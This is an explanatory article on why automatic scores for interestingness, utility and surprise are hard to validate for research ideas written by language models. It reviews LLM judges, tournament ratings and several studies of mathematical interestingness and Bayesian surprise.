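# Why automatic scores for interestingness, utility and surprise are hard to validate when judging research ideas written by language models

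## How research systems score their own ideas, and what validating a score requires

An automated research system is a program, usually built around one or more large language models (LLMs), that proposes research ideas and often also runs the experiments and writes the paper. A language model can write ideas much faster than anyone can test them, so the system needs a way to choose which ones to keep. Most systems use a score, which is a number that stands for how novel, interesting, useful or surprising an idea is. The score very often comes from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare ideas.

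An automatic score is a proxy for a quality that nobody can measure directly. Validating the score means checking that it tracks that quality. For novelty this is hard but conceivable, because one can compare a verdict with the published literature. Interestingness, meaning how far an idea deserves the attention of a given person or community, has no agreed definition. Utility, meaning how useful it would be to know the answer or carry out the idea, depends on who would use it, and surprise depends on what somebody believed beforehand. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) lists novelty, feasibility and impact as the usual criteria and concludes that the lack of standard metrics leaves assessment "vague and subjective".

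### Systems that choose their own questions

A system has less need to score its ideas when a user supplies the research question, because the user has already decided that the question deserves an answer. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) calls this the goal-driven setting. The system generates a relevant hypothesis, designs an experiment, writes and runs the code, and draws a conclusion.

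An open-ended research system chooses its own questions and works in a loop. It proposes ideas, scores them, selects a few to test, records the results, and uses that record to propose more ideas. Because the scores guide selection, scoring errors can affect later rounds. If a dull idea gets a high score, the system uses an experiment to test it, then draws on it in the next round of proposals.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) notes that several systems also use "open-ended" in a weaker sense, for a large search space with no known optimum, where the system sets its own sub-goals but someone else has defined what counts as better. In the paper's full sense, agents must formulate the problem themselves, including the fitness function or benchmark. The difference matters a lot for scoring. Arbor, the agent in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026),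 improves an artifact under a fixed objective and evaluator, so a new version can be judged by whether it scores higher.

In *CytoCoScientist*, Huo, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran one biological research system with and without a single measure for ranking candidates. When the task was to remove noise from single-cell gene-expression data, the system ranked candidates by mean squared error and found a method with 4.7% less error than the strongest baseline. When the task was to explore molecular changes associated with death from sepsis, no single number could rank the candidates. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) reports that designers in this situation usually select ideas by an LLM judge's ratings of novelty and quality, or by similarity to later papers, and that there are reasons to distrust both methods.

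### Ideas, hypotheses and results

A judge may be given an idea before anyone has worked on it, a hypothesis that data can test, or a finished result. In the first case, the judge has only a title and perhaps a page of prose. The judge can compare these with earlier papers but has to predict everything else.

A program can determine whether a testable hypothesis is true, but not whether it matters. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* uses LLM-written hypotheses about two machine-learning benchmarks for which complete tables of results already exist, so the researchers can look up whether each claim is true and compare the answer with what a panel of other LLMs expected.

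A finished result, usually a paper, gives the judge the most evidence, and researchers can compare the judge's scores with conference decisions on papers written by people. But the score reflects both the idea and its execution, so a good idea with a broken experiment deserves a low score as a paper. Showing that a model can review papers is therefore weak evidence that it can rank ideas.

### Turning an opinion into a number

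The simplest method is to ask a model for a rating, say from 1 to 10. This takes only one call per idea, but a 7 has no fixed meaning. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, ran into this problem when they built an automatic reviewer for finished papers and had to choose the rating at which "reject" becomes "accept". They chose 6 for OpenAI's GPT-4o but 8 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, because its ratings were persistently too high. Prompts can also push a model to spread its ratings out. One prompt in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tells the model to give a 1 or a 9 wherever a quality is clearly poor or excellent.

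A system can also ask a model the same yes-or-no question many times and use the share of "yes" answers as the score, as Agarwal and colleagues do when they ask whether a hypothesis is true. If 21 of 30 answers are "yes", the score is 0.70, with a sampling error of about 0.08. Taking more samples reduces that error but doesn't correct a model's tendency to answer "yes" for a bad reason, because that tendency affects every sample.

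Other systems avoid absolute ratings and ask which of two ideas is better. To turn the verdicts into a ranking, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each idea $i$ a hidden strength $s_i$ and sets

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

The chance that the judge prefers idea $i$ to idea $j$ depends only on the gap between their strengths. Equal strengths give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable. The Elo rating used in chess follows the same curve in different units and is updated after every match. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one.

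The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every idea's rating changes nothing. Ratings from separate tournaments are therefore not comparable unless some ideas or known reference points appear in both, and the top-rated idea in a tournament may still be poor. A judge that chose at random would also produce a ranking. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a study of debating models, checks for this by testing its fitted ratings against a coin-flip model, and the same test can be applied to research ideas.

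Google's Co-Scientist generates competing hypotheses for a scientist's research goal and ranks them in a tournament. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) found in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that Elo ratings rose as the system spent more time computing, across 203 research goals. Strictly, the rise shows only that the judge rated the later hypotheses higher, and the researchers warn that the metric is automatic and has no independent ground truth behind it. They also had experts rank the outputs of four systems, but on only 11 goals. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36 (1 is best), only slightly better than the 2.5 expected if the experts had no preference.

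A trained reward model goes one step further than a tournament. Instead of a separate strength for each idea, it has a neural network that computes a strength $r(x)$ from the text $x$. Training shows the network pairs in which people preferred idea $x_w$ to idea $x_l$, and lowers the loss

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x_w)-r(x_l))}},$$

which is small when the preferred idea gets the clearly higher strength. Afterwards the network can score an idea that nobody has compared with anything. It also reproduces whatever lay behind the preferences, whether that was interest in the question or a liking for fluent prose.

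### The AI Scientist's ratings of its own ideas

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners presented in August 2024, is the best-known early system that rates its own ideas for interestingness. A user supplies a working piece of machine-learning code and one or two seed ideas, and a language model writes about fifty more. The model gives each idea an experimental plan and ratings from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, an index of scientific papers, and labels each idea as novel or not.

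Lu and colleagues print one idea in full, a two-branch design for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The language model rated the idea 9 for interestingness, 8 for feasibility and 8 for novelty. The system then ran the experiments and wrote a paper, which the automatic reviewer scored 5 overall and marked "Reject". Accepted papers at the conference whose guidelines the reviewer follows average about 6. A good idea can lead to a weak paper, so the low review score does not contradict the high ratings for the idea. Still, the researchers mention this idea when they note that language models overestimate interestingness, feasibility and novelty.

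Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the system independently for *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* and reported that the three ratings appeared arbitrary and played no part in later steps. The user's seed ideas also had to include such ratings, again with no visible effect. Only the novelty label changed the workflow, and the system applied it readily. In their run, it labelled micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, a well-established technique, as novel. In the original experiments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had labelled 49 of its 51 diffusion ideas novel, and GPT-4o had labelled all 51 of its ideas on another topic novel.

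The system is designed to add review scores from finished papers to an archive that informs the next ideas. To save time, however, Lu and colleagues generated the ideas without waiting for the reviews, and they saw no drop in the average review score. Perhaps the feedback carried little information, or perhaps it did improve the ideas but the reviewer could not detect the improvement.

Successors to The AI Scientist have largely dropped the self-ratings. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that needs no starting code and writes proposals resembling an abstract, searching the literature as it goes. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) covers both versions. The one with starting code keeps its three ratings. The other has fields for the hypothesis, related work, experiments and risks, but none for a score,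 and its prompt asks only for an "interestingly new" proposal. Evaluation comes later, when an LLM picks the best experiment at the end of each stage and a reviewer scores the finished paper. The team sent three manuscripts to a conference workshop, and one scored above the average acceptance threshold, but people had selected the most promising outputs at every stage.

### Reliable and wrong

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements, or different raters, agree. Validity is how well a score measures the quality it is named after. An invented example shows how a score can be highly reliable but not valid at all. In it, an LLM judge rates five ideas for interestingness twice, and a panel of experts rates the same ideas. The experts' ratings are the standard for checking the judge's scores.

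| Idea | Length in words | Judge, first run | Judge, second run | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 320 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 250 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 180 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| E | 100 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Correlation describes how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (in perfect step). The judge's two runs correlate at 0.98, so it is highly reliable. But its first run correlates at −0.01 with the experts' scores and at 0.99 with the word count, so it is measuring length.

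Pairwise accuracy also measures agreement, as the share of idea pairs in which the judge picks the idea that ranks higher on the yardstick. Guessing at random would give 50% on average. Five ideas make ten pairs, and the judge agrees with the experts on five of them, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing.

The judge would also have passed both tests if the experts had shared its preference for long write-ups. Detecting this requires a test of discriminant validity, which is whether a measure can be distinguished from measures of other qualities. A researcher can cut all ideas to the same length and check whether the judge still agrees with the experts, or ask the judge to rate novelty and feasibility as well and check whether the ratings ever diverge. If all three ratings always rise and fall together, they provide no more information than one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*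 (2026) recommends reporting correctness, novelty, significance and a dozen other properties separately, which only helps if the measures can distinguish between them.

The human baseline used to validate a score also needs checking. On 500 conference papers, Lu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between the scores of two human reviewers and 0.18 between their automatic reviewer's scores and the average human score. They concluded that the model agrees with the average reviewer better than reviewers agree with one another. This comparison favors the model because an average is less noisy than a single reviewer's score. If any two reviewers correlate at 0.14, one reviewer should correlate at roughly 0.21 with the average of three others, which is slightly higher than the model's 0.18.

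### Reporting, filtering and rewarding

How much validity a score needs depends on how it is used. The least demanding use is reporting quality, as when a results table gives the average score of each system's ideas. Random errors largely cancel over hundreds of ideas, but the score must be right on average and must not favour one system's style. A score that fails these requirements misleads readers but does not change the ideas themselves.

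Filtering requires a more accurate score because errors on individual ideas matter, especially among the top scorers. Suppose that score and true quality both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.2. The best-scoring idea out of 100 will typically lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the score but only about 0.5 above it in quality, because most of its high score comes from errors in its favor. Filters also wrongly reject good ideas, which then tend to go untested. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 17 research pipelines, which use novelty checks as hard filters, advisory scores or rankings. They also audited seven existing checks and found that the ones that rejected the most unoriginal work also rejected the most ideas that human researchers later carried out.

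An automatic reviewer can be accurate enough overall to report and still be poor at filtering out weak papers. The reviewer in Yamada and colleagues' 2026 paper reached a balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) of 66% on papers from 2025, the same as the human benchmark. Yet it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected. The corresponding figure for humans was 17%, though it comes from a different conference.

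A score needs the most validation when it is used as a reward for search or training, because the ideas then change in response to the score. If a judge favours long write-ups, a filter that uses it can only pick the longest ones available, but a system that learns from it will write longer ones. The ideas will soon fall outside the range in which anyone compared the judge with experts. People therefore have to rate what the system produces after optimisation, even if the score was validated beforehand.

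In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used a language model's judgements to guide training in this way, though for agents in simulated worlds and not for research ideas. The model sorted possible practice tasks into interesting and boring, and the training procedure multiplied the sampling weight of boring tasks by 0.001. If the model wrongly labels a task boring, agents almost never practise it, so the mistake is unlikely to be discovered. Zhang and colleagues criticise older hand-made formulas for novelty by citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Agents could satisfy those formulas with many trivial solutions that differed only superficially. Zhang and colleagues hope that a model of human judgement will do better, but Goodhart's law also applies to the model's judgements when they are used as a target.

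### Which quality a study has measured

Many validation studies measure novelty or overall preference rather than interestingness. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, equates evaluating generated ideas with assessing their novelty, whether by human experts, by LLM prompts or by how many earlier papers are similar. The audit by Liu and colleagues covers only novelty. The experts who judged Co-Scientist rated novelty and impact and gave an overall preference. Good agreement in any of these studies would not show whether a judge can recognise an interesting idea.

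A scale's name does not establish what raters had in mind. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, for example, measures novelty by asking how far hypotheses introduce "new, unseen, and interesting ideas". A rater who finds a hypothesis new but dull has no clear way to answer.

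## What "interesting" and "useful" could mean, and whether the meaning can be learned

Whether a hypothesis is interesting depends on who reads it, what they already know, which alternatives they have in mind, when they read it and why. Whether it is useful depends on who would use it, for which decision, and how else they could spend the effort. A score such as 7 out of 10 for interestingness leaves these details unstated. Two raters who assume different details can both answer correctly and still disagree, in which case no judge can match both of them.

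### One hypothesis, six readers

The ratings below are invented, and every row uses the same hypothesis: "Changing the order of the examples in a prompt affects a language model's accuracy more than doubling their number does."

| Reader | Situation | Interesting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Maintains a product that relies on such prompts | 6 | 9 |
| Theorist | Studies why order matters to language models at all | 8 | 4 |
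| Specialist | Published this very result three years ago | 2 | 2 |
| The same specialist, four years ago | Had not yet run the experiment | 9 | 7 |
| Reviewer | Has just read forty variations on the idea from one system | 3 | 6 |
| Physician | Is looking for research on sepsis | 1 | 1 |

The specialist's two rows differ only in date and knowledge. The reviewer may know as little about the answer as the specialist did four years ago, but compares the idea with forty near-copies. The engineer and the theorist have different purposes, so their two ratings are in opposite order. The average interestingness rating is 4.8, but no reader's rating is within a point of it.

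Usefulness is the easier word, because decision theory has a formula for it once someone fills in the blanks. Let $a$ stand for the actions open to a reader, $\theta$ for the unknown answer, and $u(a,\theta)$ for how well an action turns out. The value of learning the answer is

$$V = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a u(a,\theta)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,\theta)\big],$$

the expected result of choosing with the answer in hand, minus the expected result of the best choice without it. Suppose the engineer has one free week. Reordering the examples will add 4 points of accuracy if the hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false, while writing more examples will add 2 points either way. An engineer who gives the hypothesis a 50% chance expects 2 points from either plan but 3 points on average after learning the answer, so the answer is worth 1 point. At a 90% chance it is worth only 0.2 points,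 and to an engineer who cannot change the order it is worth nothing.

The formula needs a list of decisions, but much basic research is useful for decisions that nobody has listed yet. Interestingness lacks even a formula like this. People have proposed many definitions, which differ mostly in which details they specify and how they specify them.

### Measures written by hand

Automated mathematics ran into the problem early, because a program can derive true statements without end and almost all of them are dull. Douglas Lenat's AM, the Automated Mathematician of the 1970s, explored elementary set theory and number theory using hand-written rules of thumb. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) puts their number at 243. Some of the rules rated a concept by how many examples it had or by its links to concepts that already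 had high ratings, and AM used the ratings to choose what to explore next. It reached the prime numbers this way (Gangloff, 2026, *What makes a theorem interesting?*). A high rating meant, in effect, that a concept was interesting to Lenat.

HR, a program that Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh described around 2000, replaced the long rule list with a few measures that apply to any concept. Tsoukalas and colleagues re-implemented five of them. Applicability is the share of known cases that satisfy the concept. Comprehensibility is one divided by the number of steps used to construct the concept, and parsimony is one divided by the number of arguments the concept takes. Productivity is the share of the theory's other entries that build on the concept. Their novelty formula, as printed, gives the share of entries with exactly the same examples as the concept, so it is high for the least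 novel concepts.

Each measure is clear but easy to satisfy with something worthless. For example, among the whole numbers from 1 to 20, "is prime" has an applicability of 0.4 and "is even" has 0.5, while "is equal to itself" has the maximum of 1.

Researchers in data mining, the search for patterns in large databases, met the same difficulty and split their measures into two groups. Objective measures are calculated from the data alone. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records, of which 5,200 belong to women and 500 to pregnant patients. The rule "if pregnant, then female" holds in 100% of the cases it applies to, and it makes "female" 1.9 times as likely as in the records as a whole. Suppose also that 12% of the patients on a certain drug return within a month, against 8% of all patients. That rule is much weaker on both measures (12% and 1.5 times), but it is the one a doctor would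 want to see. Subjective measures therefore add information about the user. They assess whether a pattern contradicts what the user believes (unexpectedness) or whether the user can act on it (actionability). They fill two of the blanks, but somebody has to write down the user's beliefs and options.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress fills the blanks with the learner itself. An observation is interesting to a learning agent if it lets the agent compress its past observations better. If $h$ is the agent's history and $L(h)$ the number of bits it needs to store that history, the reward for a learning step is

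$$r = L_{\text{before}}(h) - L_{\text{after}}(h).$$

A learner that needs 1,000 bits to store its history, notices a regularity and then needs only 600 scores 400. Random noise scores zero because no learning will ever shorten it, and a pattern the learner already knows scores zero because the learner has already made that saving. This matches the way people lose interest in something once they have learned it. The measure is related to Bayesian surprise, which measures how far an observer's beliefs move. But something new to one program may already be known to every scientist, and Gangloff objects that such definitions don't address what people would find worth pursuing.

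Gangloff also gives counterexamples to the single measures now in use. The ratio of proof length to statement length is meant to find short statements with deep reasons, but a routine computation can have a long proof, and Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. A reformulation that shortens many proofs is valuable even though it adds no new fact. A dull generalisation is new, but its proof is a routine adaptation of an old one.

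### Taking the notion from human text

OMNI uses a language model instead of a formula to judge what is interesting. Zhang and colleagues hold that "interesting" and "worthwhile" are hard to define explicitly, although people recognise them easily, and they quote the American judge Potter Stewart's "I know it when I see it." They propose that a language model has already learned the notion from its training text, because people constantly write about what interests and bores them.

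If this is right, the remaining question is how well the model has absorbed it, and OMNI's experiments test that only narrowly. Zhang and colleagues used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and labeled 15 of its tasks interesting. They added 90 tasks they labeled boring, mostly numerical repeats such as collecting a given number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks the agent would always fail. An agent trained with the language model's filter learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 for an agent whose curriculum was based only on its learning progress and 3 for one trained on randomly sampled tasks. The filter did nearly as well as an oracle that used the researchers' own labels.

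So GPT-3, the model in that experiment, could tell a task from its near-repeats, and could also tell interesting tasks from boring ones that were combinations or synonyms of them. That is useful for a system that tends to repeat itself. But the researchers set the standard themselves, based on whether a task was new or redundant, and didn't ask a group of people which tasks they found interesting. Since Goodhart's law applies to their model as well, Zhang and colleagues suggest correcting it with new human ratings as often as necessary.

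In the successor system, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a language model invents tasks and writes the code for the simulated worlds in which a robot practises them. A second call to a language model compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and discards it if it is not interestingly different. Few rating prompts specify the comparison this explicitly. However, the evidence that these judgements are right is limited. A study with 50 participants tested only whether the system could tell that a robot had completed a task (people and system agreed 72.7% of the time). The paper's measure of progress counts a task only if a language model calls it interesting, which gives a built-in advantage to a system that selects tasks on that basis. A separate measure, which counts how many regions of a map of task descriptions the system fills, does not depend on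 the model's verdict. It also favoured the full system, but it measures diversity rather than interestingness.

### Searching for a formula by machine

Tsoukalas and colleagues return to explicit formulas for interestingness and use a program to search for them. Their environment, FERMAT, starts from a few definitions, such as zero, the successor function and equality. An agent builds new definitions by combining old ones, states conjectures, and passes them to an automatic theorem prover. Because the number of possible combinations grows quickly, the agent needs an interestingness score to decide which concepts to develop.

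EvoAbstract finds that score by evolution. A language model writes short Python programs that compute a score from a concept's features, such as its number of examples or its construction history. Each program guides the agent through a series of runs, and the programs that lead to the most discoveries serve as parents for the next generation. Every eight rounds, a language model extracts reusable pieces from the best programs and puts them in a library. Without this library, the method is essentially the earlier algorithm FunSearch.

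The agent earns a point when it makes a discovery, which means producing an item on a fixed list. For number theory, the list has 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. For finite fields, it has 67 items. People wrote these lists, so the measure depends partly on human selection even though the agent learns from its own exploration. Gangloff describes it as independent of what humans select.

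Starting from basic arithmetic, an agent that chose at random found an average of 4.4 listed items per 60-second run. With comprehensibility, the best of the HR measures, the average was 8.6. Programs that GPT-4o wrote in a single attempt averaged 6.5, and the best of 64 reached 9.5. The best evolved programs reached 22.4 without the library and 24.0 with it, though the second figure varied a lot across the four repetitions (standard deviation 10.5). The version without the library did slightly better from the other two starting points. Evolution clearly helped, but the evidence that the library helped is weak.

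The result shows that a program can learn to steer towards one textbook's contents. The same list supplied both the training signal and the final score, so the result doesn't show whether the learned formula would pick out interesting mathematics that is not on the list. Some of the formula's ratings also look doubtful. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the best programs rated the concept of equality far too highly, which filled the theory with redundant or empty statements. Equality is useful early on for reaching the listed items, and such concepts will score well on a measure of progress towards a list whether or not anyone finds them interesting.

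### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff reverses the procedure and starts with choices that mathematicians have already made. Mathlib, the main library of machine-checked mathematics for the proof assistant Lean, contains about 237,000 hand-written theorems. Most are minor lemmas, but people have singled some out in three ways. Contributors list 3,205 theorems as main results in the documentation of their files. Curators link theorems from four lists, including a list of 100 famous theorems and an undergraduate curriculum. The mathematical community has given names to 1,684 theorems, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

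Gangloff treats each practice as an evaluator $c$ with its own taste. A theorem $x$ has a profile $\varphi(x)$, a list of measurable features such as the length of the statement, the size of the proof, and the height of the chain of earlier results beneath it. The evaluator attaches a weight to each feature, and interestingness is the weighted sum

$$I_c(x) = \langle w_c, \varphi(x)\rangle = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\varphi_k(x).$$

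Nobody can observe this number, only whether the evaluator singled out the theorem. The model assumes that a higher value makes this more likely, with probability $1/(1+e^{-(b_c+I_c(x))})$, where $b_c$ reflects how often the evaluator singles out theorems in general. Fitting the model to the recorded choices recovers the weights, so the definition explicitly depends on the evaluator and is completed from data.

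Gangloff measures success by AUROC, which here is the chance that a score ranks a singled-out theorem above another theorem from the same subfield. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. All figures come from theorems held out of the fitting. The language-model judge is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 2024 model, which received each theorem's statement without the theorem's name.

| Predictor | Main results of a file | Curated lists | Named theorems |
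|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Height of the chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features available once the proof exists | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All these features plus the judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The combination does better than any single measure, which counts against every system that relies on just one. The features also beat the judge in all three columns, but they draw on the proof, which the judge was not shown. When Gangloff gave the judge the proof as well, on a subset of about 24,000 theorems, the judge matched the features on main results and named theorems and led by 0.045 on the curated lists. Gangloff attributes that lead to knowledge of the canon, meaning which results people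 teach and survey. That knowledge is about the community, so it can't be measured from the theorem itself.

In the table, interestingness also differs from one kind of usefulness, which is how often later proofs use a theorem. Later use is a poor guide to which theorems people single out, and adding it to the other features changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. It is a better guide to which definitions contributors list as main ones, with an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.609 for the features available beforehand and 0.549 for the judge. A system that proposes new concepts would therefore have to wait to see whether anyone uses them.

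#### How much of the taste is shared

If interestingness were merely subjective, each evaluator would need its own weights. Gangloff splits each set of weights into a common part and a personal deviation, $w_c = w_0 + \delta_c$, and asks how much predictive power survives when the deviation is dropped:

$$s_c = \frac{\text{AUROC}_c(w_0) - \tfrac12}{\text{AUROC}_c(w_c) - \tfrac12}.$$

For main results, the common weights reach 0.758 and the evaluator's own weights reach 0.783, so the common weights achieve 91% of the gain over 0.5 that the evaluator's own weights do (0.258/0.283). The share is 99% for the curated lists and 98% for named theorems. The common weights give higher scores to theorems whose proofs are long relative to the statement, depend on a deep chain of earlier results and draw on several subfields. They give lower scores to theorems whose statements are improbable under a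 general language model, perhaps because famous theorems resemble text that is common in the model's training data.

These percentages describe the part of each evaluator's choices that the features can predict. An AUROC of 0.783 leaves plenty unpredicted, and taste may account for some of the rest. The common weights were also fitted to all three evaluators at once. Gangloff also ran a harder test, learning weights from one evaluator and applying them to another, and the same formula gives shares between 73% and 95% for those results. The agreement is still substantial, but a score learned from named theorems loses about a quarter of its signal when it is used to find the main results of a file.

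Taste turned out not to differ between subfields. Weights fitted separately to algebra, topology and so on predicted slightly worse than pooled weights, as did separate weights for about 30 categories of research papers. Individuals do differ. Gangloff looked at which of their results 500 prolific authors chose to state in the introductions of their papers, and estimated each author's deviation twice, once from each half of the author's papers. The two estimates correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same category and 0.01 for two different authors. Personal taste is therefore stable and measurable, but its effect is small. Knowing an author's deviation improved predictions by only 0.008.

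The common taste carries over in part to other communities. Metamath and HOL Light are older proof libraries than Mathlib, with different logics and contributors. Weights from Mathlib ranked Metamath's famous theorems almost as well as weights fitted on Metamath (0.769 against 0.778), and ranked HOL Light's theorems named after people better than weights fitted on HOL Light (0.749 against 0.715). They did worse than guessing (0.416) on Metamath results with other kinds of names. Most of those are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, which people name because they refer to them constantly rather than because they find them deep.

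#### How far the result reaches

Together, these findings are good evidence that interestingness is not just a matter of personal taste, at least among mathematicians. It is less clear how far they support automatic scores for research ideas.

For any two of the three labels, only 3% to 10% of the theorems that carry at least one carry both. The groups could still share a common taste, because each picks only about one theorem in a hundred. From the published counts, roughly 230 theorems are both main results and named, about ten times the 23 expected if the two groups had chosen independently. Still, evaluators who weigh features alike mostly pick different theorems, which matters for a system that has to choose ten particular ideas.

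Selections also reflect factors other than interest. Gangloff points out that well-known authors get more attention, that results are named after whoever proved them first, and that a curriculum includes what is easy to teach. The labels don't include the reasons for a selection. The evaluators share an education, so their agreement may reflect what mathematicians have collectively learned to value.

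The features that predict best come from the proof, and a research idea has no proof. "In advance" here means after a theorem has been proved but before anyone has used it. In ordinary research papers, Gangloff compared the results that authors state in the introduction with the other results in the same paper. Features of the statement alone reached an AUROC of 0.529, barely better than guessing, while features of the proof reached 0.626 and the judge reached 0.669. The judge did not seem to be relying on memorized papers, since it scored slightly higher on papers posted after its release.

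Finally, the method cannot reliably choose between close variants. For 1,467 singled-out theorems, Gangloff had a language model write weaker, more special, more general and trivial versions, and kept those that an automatic prover could prove. A set of features fitted to this task put the real theorem first in 55% of the groups, but most of its advantage over guessing came from the surrounding text, which the library's contributors had written to lead up to the real theorem. Without that text, the figure fell to 33%, compared with 21% for guessing, and even this small gain mostly vanished on types of variant that the fitting had not included. A system that generates ideas in bulk produces many close variants, so it would constantly have to choose between them.

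### Asking people directly

Researchers can ask people directly instead of relying on records of what they selected. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) did this for competition mathematics, with two groups of people and twelve language models.

For the first study, they recruited 63 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person thought about ten problems for at least a minute each and rated how interesting and how difficult each one was, from 0 to 100. The problems came from a pool of 18: eight from American school competitions, eight altered versions of those, and two controls, one of which was "What is 28 + 13?" The instructions deliberately let participants interpret interestingness however they wished.

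The models' average ratings followed the human averages well. The squared correlation, the share of variation that two sets of ratings have in common, ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 depending on the model. Two random halves of the human participants reached 0.72 with each other, so the best models did about as well as the data allow. As with The AI Scientist's reviewer, the comparison slightly favors the models, because it measures them against the average of all participants rather than half of them. Agreement is also easier on a pool that runs from simple addition to a hard system of equations than it would be on a pool of serious candidates.

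The agreement is weaker when the spread of ratings is compared. Mishra and colleagues measured how far individual ratings of a problem would have to move, on average, to turn a model's spread of ratings into the human one. The distance was 12.4 points for Mistral 7B, a small model, and 21.9 for OpenAI's o3, compared with 9.5 between two halves of the human participants. Most models gave a problem nearly the same rating every time, while people differed. Pooling the answers of four models reduced the distance to about 9, which suggests that a mixture of judges can imitate the variety of human opinion even when no single judge does.

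The models' ratings also did not clearly separate interestingness from difficulty. The squared correlation between the two ratings was 0.47 for a typical participant, above 0.8 for most models, and 0.96 for o3, whose interestingness score therefore added almost no information to its difficulty score. Noise may explain part of the gap between participants and models, since each participant gave only one rating per problem and noise lowers correlations, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts about discriminant validity. In Gangloff's data, difficulty for an automatic prover was a weak sign of interest, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.56.

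In the second study, 48 participants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad each rated four past problems and said what makes a problem interesting. Most problems received only one or two ratings, too few to compare participants with models on each problem, so Mishra and colleagues compared their reasons. Participants rated the importance of eleven criteria, such as an elegant solution or a surprising result, and their answers for each criterion covered the whole range from "not important" to "very important". Most models, asked 50 times, used only one or two levels for a given criterion. To explain their ratings of particular problems, participants most often chose a simple and elegant statement, a solution that needs no sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution.

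Mishra and colleagues then studied problems written by language models, the case that matters for a system judging its own ideas. They asked three models to write 30 interesting problems each. After they removed 12 invalid problems, 30 new participants rated 24 of the rest without knowing where they came from. The average ratings were close to 60 out of 100 for each model's problems.

A model's agreement with people on the human-written problems did not predict its agreement on the new ones. Across models, the correlation between the two was −0.45, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.165). With only about a dozen models, the true value could be anywhere from roughly −0.8 to 0.2, so a strong positive relation is unlikely. GPT-OSS-120B agreed best with people on the new problems, with a correlation of 0.34, or 0.11 when squared, against the 0.48 to 0.78 on human-written problems.

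Mishra and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of problem differ, since their texts form separate clusters when a program maps them by meaning. The narrower range of quality probably also contributed. Every generated problem was an attempt at an interesting one, and the set had no equivalent of 28 + 13, so the judges had to make finer distinctions and the human ratings used to check them were noisier. A research system faces both difficulties because it has to rank its own ideas, all of which are meant to be interesting. High agreement on human-written material is therefore not enough to validate its judge.

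## Surprise defined as a change in a model's beliefs

A system can score how surprising a result is without asking anyone whether it is interesting. It records what a language model expects before an experiment, shows the model the outcome, and measures how far its answers change. Agarwal and colleagues built AutoDiscovery, an open-ended system that uses this score to count its discoveries and decide what to test next. They chose surprise partly because earlier research had linked it to citations. They also distrust automatic ratings of interestingness because human scientists disagree so much about what is interesting.

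The measure comes from research on vision. Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, defined surprise as the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing some data. If the observer gives each possible model of the world $M$ a probability $P(M)$, and the data $D$ change it to $P(M \mid D)$, the Bayesian surprise is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(M \mid D)\,\|\,P(M)\big) = \sum_M P(M \mid D)\,\log\frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(M)}.$$

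This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. With base-2 logarithms, a doubling of one model's probability corresponds to one unit, which *Novelty or Surprise?* calls a "wow".

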